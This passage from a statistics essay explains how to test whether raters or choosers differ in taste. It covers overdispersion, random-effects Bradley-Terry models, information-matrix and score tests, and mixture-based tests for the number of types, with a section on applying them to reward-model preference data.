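With ten votes, this is 2.5 × (1 + 9 × 0.36) = 2.5 × 4.24 = 10.6. Of this, 1.6 is chance within a type and 9 is the difference between types. The factor of 4.24 is what the Pearson ratio estimates when an analyst calculates it across raters:

X² = sum over raters of (count − m × p)² / (m × p(1 − p))

Here p is the observed share of long answers, and the degrees of freedom are the number of raters minus one. With 20 raters, a ratio above 1.59 is significant at the 5% level, so a true factor of 4.24 would almost always be detected. This is a much better use of 20 people than asking each of them one question twice, which had only 34% power in the earlier calculation. With one vote per rater, however, X² always equals the number of raters, whatever they chose.

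The same arithmetic applies to the Vienna students, who each judged a given university five times. If a student has a firm ranking in which that university is equally likely to take any place, its number of wins is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. This count has a variance of 2.92, compared with 1.25 for five independent coin flips. The correlation between two votes is 1/3, so the factor is 1 + 4 × 1/3 = 2.33.

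### Correcting for overdispersion

The simplest remedy for overdispersion is quasi-likelihood. The analyst keeps the fitted scores, estimates a dispersion factor φ (usually the Pearson ratio) and multiplies every standard error by √φ. Selby (2024), in *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model*, mentions its use to rank academic journals, where a citation counts as a win for the journal cited. Citations in the same article are unlikely to be independent, which can make the counts overdispersed.

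If 100 raters of the two invented types cast 1,000 votes in total, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for the share of long answers. With φ = 4.24, the standard error rises to 3.3 points, so the 1,000 votes carry about as much information as 236 votes from different people.

This works if φ is estimated from counts by rater. Using the 0.55 from the pooled Vienna table would make the standard errors a quarter smaller, when with firm rankings they should be about 50% larger (√2.33 = 1.53). Even a good estimate of φ corrects only the precision of the average and doesn't show which raters differ from each other or on what.

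In the beta-binomial model, each rater has their own probability of choosing the longer answer, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average probability is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two votes by the same rater is 1/(a + b + 1). Setting a = b = 0.89 reproduces the invented example's mean of 5 and variance of 10.6, but the raters' probabilities are spread over the whole range instead of falling into two types. About 8.5% of these raters would choose exactly five long answers out of ten, compared with 2.6% in the two-type population. The dispersion factor is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether raters fall into types, but the full distribution of counts can, given enough raters.

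Lancaster and Quade combined the beta distribution with the Bradley–Terry model in 1983. Cattelan points out that in their version, two votes are dependent only if the same judge cast them on the same pair. The Vienna students saw each pair once, so for their data it would be the same as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

### A personal set of scores for each student

To link votes on different pairs, the scores themselves have to vary between students. In a random-effects model, student r has a personal score for each university:

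s(r, a) = μ(a) + U(r, a)

Here μ(a) is the average score and U(r, a) is the random effect, a personal shift drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. A student chooses a over b when s(r, a) − s(r, b) + e is positive, where e is an error with variance ω², drawn anew for each pair. The shift must differ between universities, because a shift that raised all six scores equally would cancel out of every comparison. The shifts can also be correlated, so that students who like one university more than average also tend to like another more than average.

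*Random-Effects Models for Preference Data* (Böckenholt and Tsai, 2006) applied random effects to the Vienna students, so that votes involving the same university were correlated. Such models are difficult to fit because nobody observes the personal shifts, so the probability of a student's 15 answers is an average over every value the shifts could take. Cattelan calculates that this averaging requires 303 integrals in five dimensions, or 303 in fifteen dimensions if the analyst works with the answers directly.

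Pairwise likelihood avoids these integrals by multiplying the joint probabilities of the answers taken two at a time, rather than using the joint probability of all 15. Each pair needs only a two-dimensional normal distribution, which is quick to compute. Fifteen answers form 105 pairs, and each answer appears in 14 of them, so the usual standard errors would be far too small. Cattelan corrects them using the variation between students, who are independent. The estimates approach the true values as the number of students grows. In simulations with 100 raters and four options, pairwise likelihood did about as well as full likelihood on a simple model. On a harder model, its average estimates were off by up to 16%, compared with up to 44% for another approximate method.

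Cattelan's fit to the Vienna data leaves the order of the universities unchanged but attributes most of the variation in the comparisons to differences between students. The variance ω² is 0.18, while the variance of the personal difference between Paris and St. Gallen is 2.99, so about 94% of the variation in that comparison lies between students. For Barcelona and Milan, the most similar pair, the figure is 75%. The average preference for Paris over St. Gallen is modest because students' strong and opposite preferences partly cancel out.

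Their tastes for different universities are also correlated. The correlation between the shifts for Barcelona and Milan is 0.72, with a standard error of 0.06, and the shifts for St. Gallen are negatively correlated with those for every university except Stockholm. The estimates imply that students who prefer Barcelona to St. Gallen choose Milan over Stockholm about 75% of the time, compared with about 45% for the rest (leaving aside "no preference" answers). The two pairs have no university in common, so a model with one score per university would predict no connection between them.

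The votes don't determine the individual correlations, because they only provide information about differences between scores. Cattelan shows a second set of correlations that fits exactly as well. The correlation between London and Paris is 0.05 in one set and −0.07 in the other. The variance shares and the 75% and 45% above are the same in both.

Allowing for dependence also makes the averages less certain. In the model with a "no preference" category, London's score is 23 standard errors above Stockholm's if the votes are treated as independent, and 15 with random effects. For Milan, the figure falls from 5.9 to 4.2. Assuming independence, Cattelan finds that St. Gallen scores higher than Milan with a p-value of 0.02. If the standard error should be 50% larger, the p-value is about 0.09, and the data no longer clearly support the claim that students prefer St. Gallen.

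A questionnaire completed in one sitting can't show how long these preferences last. Böckenholt (2006) explains in *Thurstonian-Based Analyses* that when people choose from only one set of options, differences between people are mixed up with variation within a person. Using fifteen overlapping pairs solves part of this problem, because ω² captures hesitation over a single pair. But a mood that lasted for the whole questionnaire would still look like a lasting preference. The link with language skills suggests that much of the difference between students is stable, because language skills change slowly.

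### Testing whether a variance is zero

The natural null hypothesis for a random-effects model is that the rater effect has zero variance. In a likelihood-ratio test, analysts fit the model with and without the effect and double the gain in log-likelihood. Ordinarily, they compare the result with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, for which the 5% cut-off is 3.84.

That distribution assumes the estimate can fall on either side of the true value. If all raters are alike, the true variance is zero, and the estimate can't go below it. In about half of all samples, the raters' counts will vary less than independent votes would on average. The best-fitting variance would then be negative if that were allowed, so the fit stops at zero, the two models coincide and the test statistic is exactly 0. With many raters, the statistic is therefore 0 about half the time and otherwise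 follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

The correct 5% cut-off for this mixture is 2.71. Using the usual cut-off of 3.84 lowers the false alarm rate to 2.5% and reduces power. A statistic of 3.0 has a p-value of 0.083 under the usual distribution and 0.042 under the mixture, so the correction can change whether a study reports hidden differences.

The half-and-half mixture is right for a single variance. The Vienna model has five variances and ten covariances for the differences from a reference university, and if all the variances are zero, the covariances must be zero too. The mixture therefore has more components, with unequal weights. Also, twice the gain in pairwise log-likelihood doesn't follow the usual chi-square distribution even without a boundary. The practical solution is to simulate many datasets from the fitted model without rater effects, refit both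 models to each, and see how often the gain is at least as large as the real one. Cattelan gives estimates rather than such a test, but differences between students account for 75% to 94% of the variation in the two comparisons above, so the test would almost certainly detect them.

Testing whether the random-effects model fits is harder. Each student chooses one of three answers to each of 15 questions, so there are about 14 million possible answer sheets but only 303 students. Pearson's chi-square has no reliable reference distribution when nearly every possible answer sheet has a count of zero. Statisticians have developed tests that use only the answers to one or two questions at a time, but Cattelan notes that nobody had yet checked how many raters these tests need with paired comparisons.

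### Other causes of overdispersion

Recorded traits explain some of the variation between the Vienna students. In Cattelan's model with student traits, good Italian adds 1.00 to Milan's score, about the gap between London and Stockholm in the basic fit. The random-effects fit didn't include languages, so its student effects include the variation due to them. If the survey hadn't asked about languages, that variation would have been unobserved heterogeneity.

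Recorded traits may explain only a small part of the differences between raters. Hatzinger and Dittrich analysed 12,216 Europeans' rankings of six sources of scientific information, such as television and the internet. They compared models by BIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. Adding age and sex to a model that assumed everyone had the same preferences lowered BIC from 21,406 to 18,100. Assuming two unobserved groups with different preferences instead lowered it to 12,650.

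Overdispersion can also come from differences in the items, even when raters have the same taste. In the earlier example, identical raters get batches of either programming questions or greetings. If they all choose the longer answer 80% of the time for programming questions and 20% of the time for greetings, the difference between batches can produce the whole variance of 10.6. Models with separate rater and item effects can help when the items weren't assigned at random.

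Drift can do the same. Suppose new instructions change everyone's probability from 0.8 to 0.2 halfway through a project. If each rater works only before or only after the change, the variance is again 10.6. If each rater casts five votes before the change and five after, the variance is 1.6, below the 2.5 expected of independent votes with the same average, so drift can also hide differences between raters.

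Position bias matters when the layout is the same for all of a rater's votes. Imagine that everyone picks the left-hand answer 80% of the time, and that the longer answer is always on the left for half the raters and always on the right for the others. The counts again look like two types with opposite tastes in length. If the data record the position, the analyst can add a term to the log-odds:

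log-odds of a over b = s(a) − s(b) + δz

where z is 1 if a has the favoured position and −1 if b does. BradleyTerry2's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), a software guide, illustrates this with baseball. Adding a term for the home team reduced the misfit from 44.1 on 36 degrees of freedom to 38.6 on 35, and playing at home multiplied a team's odds of winning by 1.35. An analyst of preference data can do the same with any recorded feature and check how far the dispersion ratio falls.

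Raters can also differ in how readily they answer "no preference". Böckenholt found that a model fits the Vienna data better if it gives each student a personal threshold for that answer. Two students with the same tastes could then give different answers because one is more willing to choose between universities they like almost equally.

Even a real difference in preference may come from a factual mistake. Strobl and colleagues pass on the explanation that Stockholm scored low because most students believed its lectures were in Swedish, when they were in English. Students who knew the lectures were in English would have had a reason to rank it higher, and a random-effects model would treat the resulting difference as one of taste.

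## Demand for alternative vehicles: score and information-matrix tests

Each Vienna student answered 15 questions, and the links between those answers showed how much the students differed. A California survey about cars collected only one choice from each of 4,654 people, yet economists found strong evidence of varied tastes. They could do this because the options had measured attributes, such as price and range, and they assumed a specific formula for how attributes affect choices.

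California was introducing quotas for vehicles that run on methanol, compressed natural gas or electricity, and policymakers needed to know how large a subsidy buyers would want. Brownstone and colleagues asked each respondent to choose among six hypothetical vehicles, drawn from 120 combinations of fuel, size and body type. McFadden and Train (2000) reanalysed the answers in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*.

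The simplest model for such data is the multinomial logit (MNL). Each vehicle has a score s, a weighted sum of its attributes, and the probability of choosing vehicle i is

P(i) = e^(s(i)) / (sum over the six vehicles of e^(s(j)))

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with scores computed from attributes, and the weights on those attributes are called taste coefficients. In the fitted model, an extra hundred miles of range adds 0.35 to a vehicle's score, regardless of who is choosing.

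A mixed logit gives each person their own coefficients, drawn from a distribution, and averages the logit probabilities over that distribution. The coefficients are random effects, like the Vienna students' personal scores, but they apply to attributes instead of options. McFadden and Train prove that a mixed logit can come as close as an analyst likes to almost any model in which people pick the option they value most. This makes it useful for forecasting, but also means it can fit well for reasons other than varied tastes.

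### Artificial variables

The average in a mixed logit has no simple formula, so a computer approximates it with random draws, 250 per respondent in one of the vehicle models. McFadden and Train therefore looked for a test that needs only the simple logit. The analyst fits that model and uses its predictions to calculate, for each respondent, the average x̄ of an attribute x over the six vehicles, weighted by their choice probabilities. Each vehicle then gets an artificial variable,

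z = ½(x − x̄)²

and the analyst fits the logit again with z as an extra attribute. If everyone has the same coefficient for x, z should not improve the fit. If coefficients vary, vehicles with unusual values of x will sell better than the simple model predicts, because a vehicle needs only some enthusiasts to be chosen, and people who dislike it can't choose it less than never.

Adding 12 artificial variables raised the log-likelihood of the vehicle model from −7,391.83 to −7,356.61. Twice the gain is 70.4, above the 5% cut-off of 21.0 for 12 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is below one in a billion. Six of the variables had coefficients larger than their standard errors.

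| Attribute | Coefficient on z | Standard error | Square root of coefficient | Taste s.d. in mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | 4.22 | 0.84 | 2.06 | 4.45 |
| Electric | 2.35 | 0.57 | 1.53 | 3.38 |
| Natural gas | 1.24 | 0.48 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Size | 21.58 | 9.50 | 4.65 | 8.08 |
| Station availability | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| Luggage space | 3.87 | 3.46 | 1.97 | 7.62 |

When taste variation is small, the coefficient on z approximates the variance of the taste coefficient, so its square root should be close to the standard deviation in the last column. The two are close only for natural gas. For the others, the variation is too large for the approximation to be accurate, so the test still detects the variation but the square root understates its size.

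Brownstone and Train had earlier fitted a series of mixed logits and chosen one with varying coefficients on four attributes, electric, natural gas, size and luggage space. The test with artificial variables picked out the same four, plus operating cost and station availability. Letting the coefficients on those two vary as well raised the log-likelihood of the mixed logit from −7,375.34 to −7,358.93. But McFadden and Train warn that the individual coefficients in the test are not a reliable guide to which attributes have varying coefficients. Some other combinations fitted as well or slightly better, including some with attributes that the test had not picked out.

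Operating cost was the attribute with the strongest evidence of a varying coefficient. Its coefficient in the mixed logit has a mean of −1.81 and a standard deviation of 4.45. If the coefficients are normally distributed, 34% of people prefer a car that costs more to run, all else equal, which is hard to believe. Some of the variance probably reflects something other than differences in taste, such as vehicle features that the survey didn't record or an interaction missing from the model. McFadden and Train mention both possibilities.

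### One vote on two options

For a comparison of a and b, let d be the difference in the attribute, x(a) − x(b), and p the fitted probability of choosing a. The weighted average is x̄ = p·x(a) + (1 − p)·x(b), so a lies (1 − p)d above it and b lies pd below it. The difference between their artificial variables is

½(1 − p)²d² − ½p²d² = ½d²(1 − 2p)

This is the regressor to add to the log-odds of choosing a. It is negative when p is above one half and positive when p is below, so a positive coefficient moves predictions towards an even split. If p is 0.9, d is 1 and the taste variance is 0.5, the log-odds fall by about 0.2, and the average probability of choosing a is about 0.88. When p is exactly one half, the regressor is zero and single votes on that pair carry no information about taste variance, as in the invented case of long and short answers.

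Differences between raters are hard to detect when each rater votes only once. Suppose raters' coefficients for a feature are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the feature difference d is 1 in half the pairs and 2 in the other half. The true win rates are 72.1% and 84.4%. The best single coefficient for all raters, 0.87, predicts 70.6% and 85.2%. Detecting a discrepancy this small with 80% power takes about 8,000 votes, each from a different person.

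McFadden and Train's simulations also show low power. In one, half of 1,000 simulated people had a coefficient of 1.5 and the rest had −0.5. The test found the difference in only 8.2% of samples, barely more than its 5% false-alarm rate. Power rose to 39.8% in a simulation where half the people cared only about one attribute and the rest only about another. McFadden and Train suggest using a lenient significance level to decide whether a model needs more random coefficients, since including too much variation is a smaller risk than missing some.

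### Several votes from the same rater

A more general derivation covers any number of votes. Give a rater the coefficient β + u, where u has mean zero and variance τ² across raters, and let y be 1 when the rater chooses a and 0 otherwise. Because u is zero on average, its first-order effect on the likelihood of the rater's votes cancels out. The leading effect comes from u², whose average is τ². The derivative of the rater's log-likelihood with respect to τ², at τ² = 0, is

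½ [ (sum of d(y − p))² − sum of d²p(1 − p) ]

Statisticians call this derivative the score (unrelated to the scores of options), and a test based on it is a score test. A positive total across raters means that the likelihood would rise if the analyst allowed a little variance. Only the variance of u appears in the formula, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whether tastes follow a bell curve or fall into types. The test also avoids the boundary problem of the likelihood-ratio test for a single variance, because the derivative can be negative even though a variance can't. The analyst must differentiate with respect to the variance, because the derivative with respect to the standard deviation is always zero when the variance is zero, whatever the data.

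With one vote, the formula becomes ½d²[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]. Since y is either 0 or 1, the part in square brackets equals (y − p)(1 − 2p). The derivative is therefore (y − p) times ½d²(1 − 2p), the same as in a test of the regressor from the previous section.

With several votes, squaring the sum also produces a cross-product for each pair of votes j and k by the same rater:

dⱼ(yⱼ − pⱼ) · dₖ(yₖ − pₖ)

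This is positive when the rater departs from the model in the same direction both times, for example by choosing the longer answer more often than predicted. Evenly matched pairs also contribute. In the invented two-type case, with d = 1 and p = ½ throughout, two votes give ¼ if the rater makes the same choice both times and −¼ otherwise, so the test counts repeated choices. With ten votes, it is the Pearson overdispersion test in another form. Unlike a count of long answers, it can also properly combine votes on pairs with different values of d and p.

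Ten votes from one person give 45 cross-products, which supply most of the test's power. In the example that needed 8,000 people with one vote each, about 40 people with ten votes each would be enough, or 400 votes in total.

### The information-matrix test

White arrived at the same formula in 1982 while looking for a general check on models fitted by maximum likelihood. If such a model is correct, the square of the first derivative of the log-likelihood equals, on average, the negative of the second derivative. Both quantities measure the information in the data, and their equality is called the information-matrix equality. White's information-matrix test checks whether it holds in the sample.

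For one vote and one coefficient, the first derivative is d(y − p) and the second is −d²p(1 − p). The difference between the two measures is therefore

d²(y − p)² − d²p(1 − p)

which is twice the derivative for taste variance. An analyst who treats all of a rater's votes as a single observation gets twice the several-vote version. Chesher (1984), in *Testing for Neglected Heterogeneity*, showed that this is no accident of the logit. In general, a score test of the hypothesis that a model's parameters have zero variance is White's test, whatever distribution the parameters would otherwise have. Chesher and Santos Silva (2002), in *Taste Variation in Discrete Choice Models*, later extended the logit to approximate moderate taste variation, again without specifying a distribution.

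With several attributes, the test can check the covariances between taste coefficients as well as their variances. A binary logit with L coefficients has L(L + 1)/2 variances and covariances in total, so testing all of them with 12 attributes would take 78 checks, compared with the 12 that McFadden and Train used.

The test can't detect anything if the model already fits every win rate exactly. Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana (2024) point out in *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models* that this happens when a logit contains only a constant, or only indicators that divide the data into groups. The differences in the formula then average exactly zero within every group. This applies to single votes on one pair of answers.

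### False alarms and the bootstrap

The analyst compares the total with its standard deviation, which analysts often estimate from the sample as a shortcut. Because the quantity being tested contains squares, its variance depends on fourth powers, which a few unusual observations can dominate. Analysts can instead calculate the variance from the fitted probabilities, which determine it completely in a logit model.

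Amengual and colleagues compared the two on simulated data in which the logit model was correct. The table gives false-alarm rates for a binary logit at a nominal 5% level. Each fit used only the choices between two of the three categories, so it had fewer observations than the full sample.

| Full sample | Shortcut | Calculated variance | Shortcut, bootstrap | Calculated variance, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
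| 125 | 55.3% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 34.3% | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 2,000 | 19.9% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

With a sample of 500, the shortcut rejected a correct model about a third of the time. In models with five categories, it did so almost every time, even with 2,000 observations.

The last two columns use a parametric bootstrap, which finds the cut-off by simulating datasets (99 here) from the fitted logit, as with the Vienna model. This removes nearly all the false alarms, including most of those from the shortcut. The bootstrap is slow for models that take days to fit, but a logit with a dozen coefficients takes a fraction of a second to fit.

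### Rejections without varied tastes

Even with a correct false-alarm rate, the test may still reject because the logistic curve is wrong, not because tastes differ. In preference data, the most obvious reason is carelessness. Suppose every rater has the same tastes but answers 5% of questions at random. A predicted probability of 0.9 becomes 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88, the same as with a taste variance of 0.5 in the earlier example. Single votes can distinguish carelessness from taste variance only if d varies among pairs with similar values of p, because at a given p the effect of taste variance grows with d² and the effect of carelessness doesn't depend on d.

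Amengual and colleagues measured how often the bootstrap version rejects in several such situations. With three categories, one attribute and 500 observations, it rejected in 98% of samples when coefficients were normally distributed and in 26% when two equal groups had different coefficients. But it also rejected in 72% of samples when the model omitted a variable, and in 18% when the data came from an ordered logit, which has a different functional form. A rejection therefore can't identify its cause. The rates also don't rank what the test detects best, because the departures differ in size. The omitted variable in their design became more spread out as the recorded attribute moved away from zero, much as the effect of a random coefficient would. Such a variable would count as hidden context, but it need not be related to who the rater was.

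Swait and Bernardino (2000), in *Distinguishing taste variation from error structure in discrete choice data*, argue that choice models routinely confuse differences in taste with differences in the random part of choices, and that shared tastes may be more common than researchers expect. Conversely, a test based on misfit can miss a real bias. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, a habit of favouring concise answers can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, even where it reverses the choice a rater would make on reflection.

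Cross-products give better protection against a wrong curve. Fitting the coefficient of d makes d(y − p) average zero over all votes, even if the curve is wrong. If the data collectors assigned items at random and raters are alike, one vote's error then doesn't help predict the error in another vote by the same person, so the cross-products average about zero. They can still be positive when raters differ in how careful they are rather than in taste, because careful raters follow the average preference more closely.

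### Comparison with mixture-based tests

The main alternative is to fit a mixture of two types and check how much the likelihood improves. Kasahara, Matsuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Testing for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Censored Duration Models*, compared both approaches on data about the time until an event, such as death or finding a job, when some people's records end before the event happens. Their EM test starts from several two-type mixtures, improves the fit of each for a few steps and penalises those in which one type's share is close to zero.

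In simulations with 500 identical people and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate was 8.3% for the information-matrix test, 5.1% for the EM test, and between 0.4% and 2.9% for a likelihood-ratio test, depending on how far apart it allowed the types to be. With two equally common types, one with an event rate 2.6 times the other's, the information-matrix test detected the difference in 17% of samples and the EM test in 34%. After correction for false alarms, these rates were 11% and 33%. None of the tests did well with a small minority. When one type made up 5% of 5,000 people, the EM test rejected the hypothesis that everyone was alike in 8% of samples and the information-matrix test in 5%.

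The same pattern appeared in records of 103 patients from Stanford's heart transplant programme. With the standard cut-offs, the information-matrix test found hidden differences under four of five sets of recorded traits. With cut-offs from simulated samples of a similar size, it found them under only one, while the EM test found them under all five.

These results count against the information-matrix test, but they don't carry over directly to votes. Kasahara and colleagues used the version with the noisy shortcut, which explains some of the test's false alarms. They also had only one duration per person, which can be enough to detect types, as it can with heights but not with votes. With several binary votes per rater, both tests can use the links between each rater's votes. A mixture test may still be more powerful when raters fall into a few distinct types, but the score test is easier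 to run and doesn't require guessing the number of types.

### Running the test on a reward model

A reward model has far too many parameters for a full information-matrix test, but an analyst can test a few features chosen in advance, such as the difference in length between two responses. The best data are votes that the model was not trained on, with a code for each rater. The analyst first fits a small logistic regression that predicts these votes from the difference in reward and the difference d in the feature. The coefficient on the reward difference corrects any general overconfidence, which could otherwise be mistaken for varied tastes because both leave votes closer to an even split than the model predicts. The regression also gives the fitted probabilities p.

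The analyst then calculates d(y − p) for each vote and sums the cross-products within each rater:

½ [ (sum of d(y − p))² − sum of d²(y − p)² ]

The test statistic is the total across raters. To find its p-value, the analyst can simulate new votes from p for the same raters and items, then refit the small regression and recalculate the total each time, keeping the reward model fixed. If the data collectors assigned items at random, the analyst can instead shuffle the rater codes among the votes, which doesn't rely on the logistic curve. Using the reward difference itself as d would test whether some raters follow the reward model more consistently than others. HH-RLHF has no rater codes, so it permits only the one-vote test, which is much weaker and more prone to misleading results.

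A search of preprints posted since 2025 found no score or information-matrix tests run on the preference data used to align AI systems. The closest match was an economics experiment. In *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), participants chose repeatedly from 17 menus, and a likelihood-ratio test decisively rejected the hypothesis that they shared the same tastes. Under that hypothesis, people could differ in how strongly they preferred an option, as long as they all leaned the same way on each menu. A score test can't separate differences in strength from differences in direction, because the variance it tests for is positive both when some raters like long answers and others dislike them, and when all raters like them to different degrees. Disagreement about direction is usually the more serious problem for a developer deciding whether one chatbot can suit everyone.

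## Young men's career choices: testing how many types exist

A score test can detect varied tastes without showing whether people fall into two types, four types or no distinct types. Economists who study careers often assume a small number of types because they are a convenient way to represent lasting differences in talents and tastes. Wolpin and Keane (1995), in *The Career Decisions of Young Men*, fitted a model of this kind to 11 years of data from the National Longitudinal Surveys, a US government programme that began following a group of teenagers and young adults in 1979. The version they published in 1997 covers 1,373 white men from the age of 16. Each year, every man was at school, in a white-collar job, in a blue-collar job, in the military or at home.

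In the model, a man picks the activity with the highest expected value over his lifetime. He considers this year's wage or enjoyment, and also how a year of school or work will affect his later wages. Random shocks, drawn anew each year, make some choices unpredictable. Types account for lasting differences between men with the same schooling and experience. A type is a set of endowments at 16, such as skill in each kind of job and enjoyment of school. In the estimates, for example, one type combines strong white-collar skills with a liking for school, and another is better suited to blue-collar work. Each man knows his endowments, but the analyst does not. The probability of a whole career is therefore an average over the types:

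P(career) = π₁P₁(career) + π₂P₂(career) + π₃P₃(career) + π₄P₄(career)

π₁ is the share of men who are type 1. P₁(career) is the probability that a type 1 man would choose each year's activity, given his schooling and experience so far, multiplied across all years.

The number of types is an input to this calculation, and Wolpin and Keane set it at four. They judged the model by its fit, which they describe as excellent for school attendance, work, occupations and wages. But a good fit with four types doesn't rule out three or five. The types also matter for the main conclusion of the 1997 version, that differences already present at 16 account for about 90% of the variance in men's lifetime utility. If that is right, policies that reach people after 16 can do little to reduce inequality.

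### Why the ordinary likelihood-ratio test fails

The obvious test for a second type is a likelihood-ratio test, which uses twice the gain in log-likelihood from fitting two types instead of one. For raters who choose between longer and shorter answers, the two-type model has two extra parameters, the second type's choice probability and its share of the raters. The usual 5% cut-off is therefore 5.99, from the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom.

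That distribution applies when a single set of parameter values describes the truth and the estimates converge on it as data accumulate. Brazzale and Mameli (2023), in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, explain why mixtures don't meet these conditions. Suppose all raters choose the longer answer half the time. The two-type model can reproduce this if the second type's share is zero, whatever its choice probability, or if both types choose the longer answer half the time, whatever their shares. No amount of data can determine the second type's choice probability in the first case, or the shares in the second.

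For a single candidate second type chosen in advance, the correct cut-off is 2.71, as in the test for a single rater variance. The fitting procedure tries every candidate and keeps the best, so the same cut-off produces more false alarms. Five independent tries at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Similar candidates give similar results, so the real increase in false alarms is smaller, but it depends on the model and the range of the search. In large samples the statistic behaves like the squared peak of a random curve, and no standard table lists its cut-offs.

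The number of votes per rater limits how large the correct cut-off can be. With m votes, each rater's count of long answers can take m + 1 values, and no mixture can fit better than a model that gives each value its observed frequency. That model has m − 1 more free parameters than a single type, so the doubled gain can't exceed a statistic that follows the ordinary chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten votes, the correct cut-off lies between 2.71 and 16.9. Using 16.9 is safe but loses power. For two votes, the correct cut-off is exactly 2.71, because a second type can improve the fit only by raising the predicted rate at which raters make the same choice twice.

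The likelihood has no such ceiling for wages and other continuous outcomes. If each type has its own average wage and variance, the likelihood goes to infinity when one type's average equals a single man's wage and its variance shrinks towards zero. Chen and Li (2009), in *Hypothesis Test for Normal Mixture Models*, prevent this with a penalty for small variances. Adding more observations per person doesn't solve the problem, because Hao and Kasahara (2023), in *Testing the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Normal Regression Models*, prove that the statistic also grows without limit in panel data, which follow the same people or firms over several periods.

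Panel data do help in another way. Suppose that log wages have a standard deviation of 1, and that two equally common types have averages 0.5 above and 0.5 below the overall average. With one wage per man, the pooled distribution looks almost normal, and a single type could have the same mean and variance. By Chen and Li's formula, the average fourth power of a log wage's distance from the mean is 2.875, compared with 3 for a single normal type. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes roughly 9,500 men. With two wages per man, the types produce a correlation of 0.25 between the wages, and about 100 men are enough if nothing else links them.

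The same problem slows estimation. Halving the error in an ordinary estimation problem takes four times as many people. When the analyst fits two types but there is only one, halving the error in the types' estimated positions can take 256 times as many people if each has one normally distributed outcome. Hao and Kasahara show that it takes 16 times as many with repeated outcomes.

### Penalties and the EM test

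The modified likelihood-ratio test stops the second type's share from going to zero. The analyst adds

c × log(4π(1 − π))

to the log-likelihood before fitting, where π is the share of one type and c sets the strength of the penalty. The term is zero when the shares are equal. With c = 1 it is −1.0 when the smaller share is 10%, −3.2 when it is 1%, and it falls without limit as the share approaches zero. The only remaining way for the second type to disappear is for its tastes to coincide with those of the first.

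This restores a simple reference distribution. Close to the null hypothesis, the two-type model now differs from the one-type model mainly in the variance between types, which can't be negative. Brazzale and Mameli report that when the types differ in a single parameter, such as one choice probability, the cut-off is again 2.71. If the types differ in several parameters, the cut-off usually has to be simulated.

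The EM test is named after expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting mixtures. The analyst chooses a few starting shares for one type, typically 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and fits the other parameters with the share fixed at each value. Two steps then improve each fit.

In the expectation step, the analyst calculates how likely each person is to belong to each type. Suppose the current estimates are that 30% of raters choose the longer answer with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.2. A rater who chose the longer answer in six of ten votes then has an 87% probability of belonging to the type that prefers longer answers. In the maximisation step, the analyst averages these probabilities to update each type's share, with a small adjustment for the penalty, and uses them as weights to re-estimate each type's tastes. After two or three rounds from each starting share, the analyst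 doubles the gain in penalised log-likelihood over the one-type model and keeps the largest result.

The procedure stops after a few rounds so that, if there is only one type, the shares stay close to their starting values and the fit can't search freely among types with almost no members. If there are two types, the updates move the share towards its true value, which improves power. With a starting share of 0.5 and no updates, the procedure is a likelihood-ratio test for two equally common types, which is simple but loses power when the true shares are unequal.

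The reference distribution still depends on the model. Chen and Li find that it is chi-square with two degrees of freedom for normal types with different variances. If the types share a variance, the reference distribution involves the larger of two independent random variables, because two equally common types flatten the distribution of the data, while unequal shares skew it.

### Simulated false alarms and power

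Chen and Li simulated 20,000 samples from a single normal type at each of two sample sizes. The table gives the false-alarm rates at a nominal 5% level. The EM test used the three starting shares above.

| People in sample | EM test, two rounds | EM test, three rounds | Modified likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| 200 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

Chen, Li and Liu (2018) extended the EM test to several other distributions in *Homogeneity testing under finite location-scale mixtures*. The false-alarm rate at the 5% level stayed between 4.8% and 5.3% across their simulations, which used 100,000 samples for each setting and between 50 and 5,000 observations per sample. The test was this accurate partly because they had first run experiments to find a penalty strength for each distribution and sample size. Weaker penalties had produced many more false alarms. An analyst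 with a different model, such as one for careers, would have to repeat those experiments or simulate the cut-off.

The two tests also have similar power. Chen and Li found that the EM test does better when the types are close to equal in size and the modified test does better when one type is rare. In one design, each sample had 100 people, a tenth of them from a type whose average was about two and a half standard deviations from everyone else's. With starting shares chosen for rare types, from 0.01 to 0.1, the EM test detected the two types in 71.5% of samples and the modified test in 71.0%. Because this is a large difference on a continuous scale, these rates are not a guide to how many raters are needed when each gives only a few votes.

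Hao and Kasahara warn that their tests may have no power to detect a type whose share shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The penalty that prevents false alarms from nearly empty types also makes real but very rare types harder to detect.

### Bootstrap and sample splitting

A parametric bootstrap from the fitted one-type model, like the one for rater effects, can replace the mathematical limit. The main condition, according to Brazzale and Mameli, is that the simulated data come from a consistently estimated distribution. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2019), in *Testing the Order of Multivariate Normal Mixture Models*, prove that the bootstrap is valid for mixtures in which each person has several normally distributed measurements.

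A mixture's likelihood can have several peaks, so an analyst who tries fifty starting values on the real data but only one on each simulated dataset will often miss the highest peak in the simulations. The simulated gains will then be too small, and the real gain will look more significant than it is. Refitting a model like Wolpin and Keane's a hundred times also takes a lot of computing time, because the computer must work out the best lifetime plan for every type each time the parameters change.

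Universal inference, which Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan proposed in 2020, needs no simulation and no reference distribution. The analyst splits the people at random into two halves, fits the two-type model to half A, and uses half B to calculate

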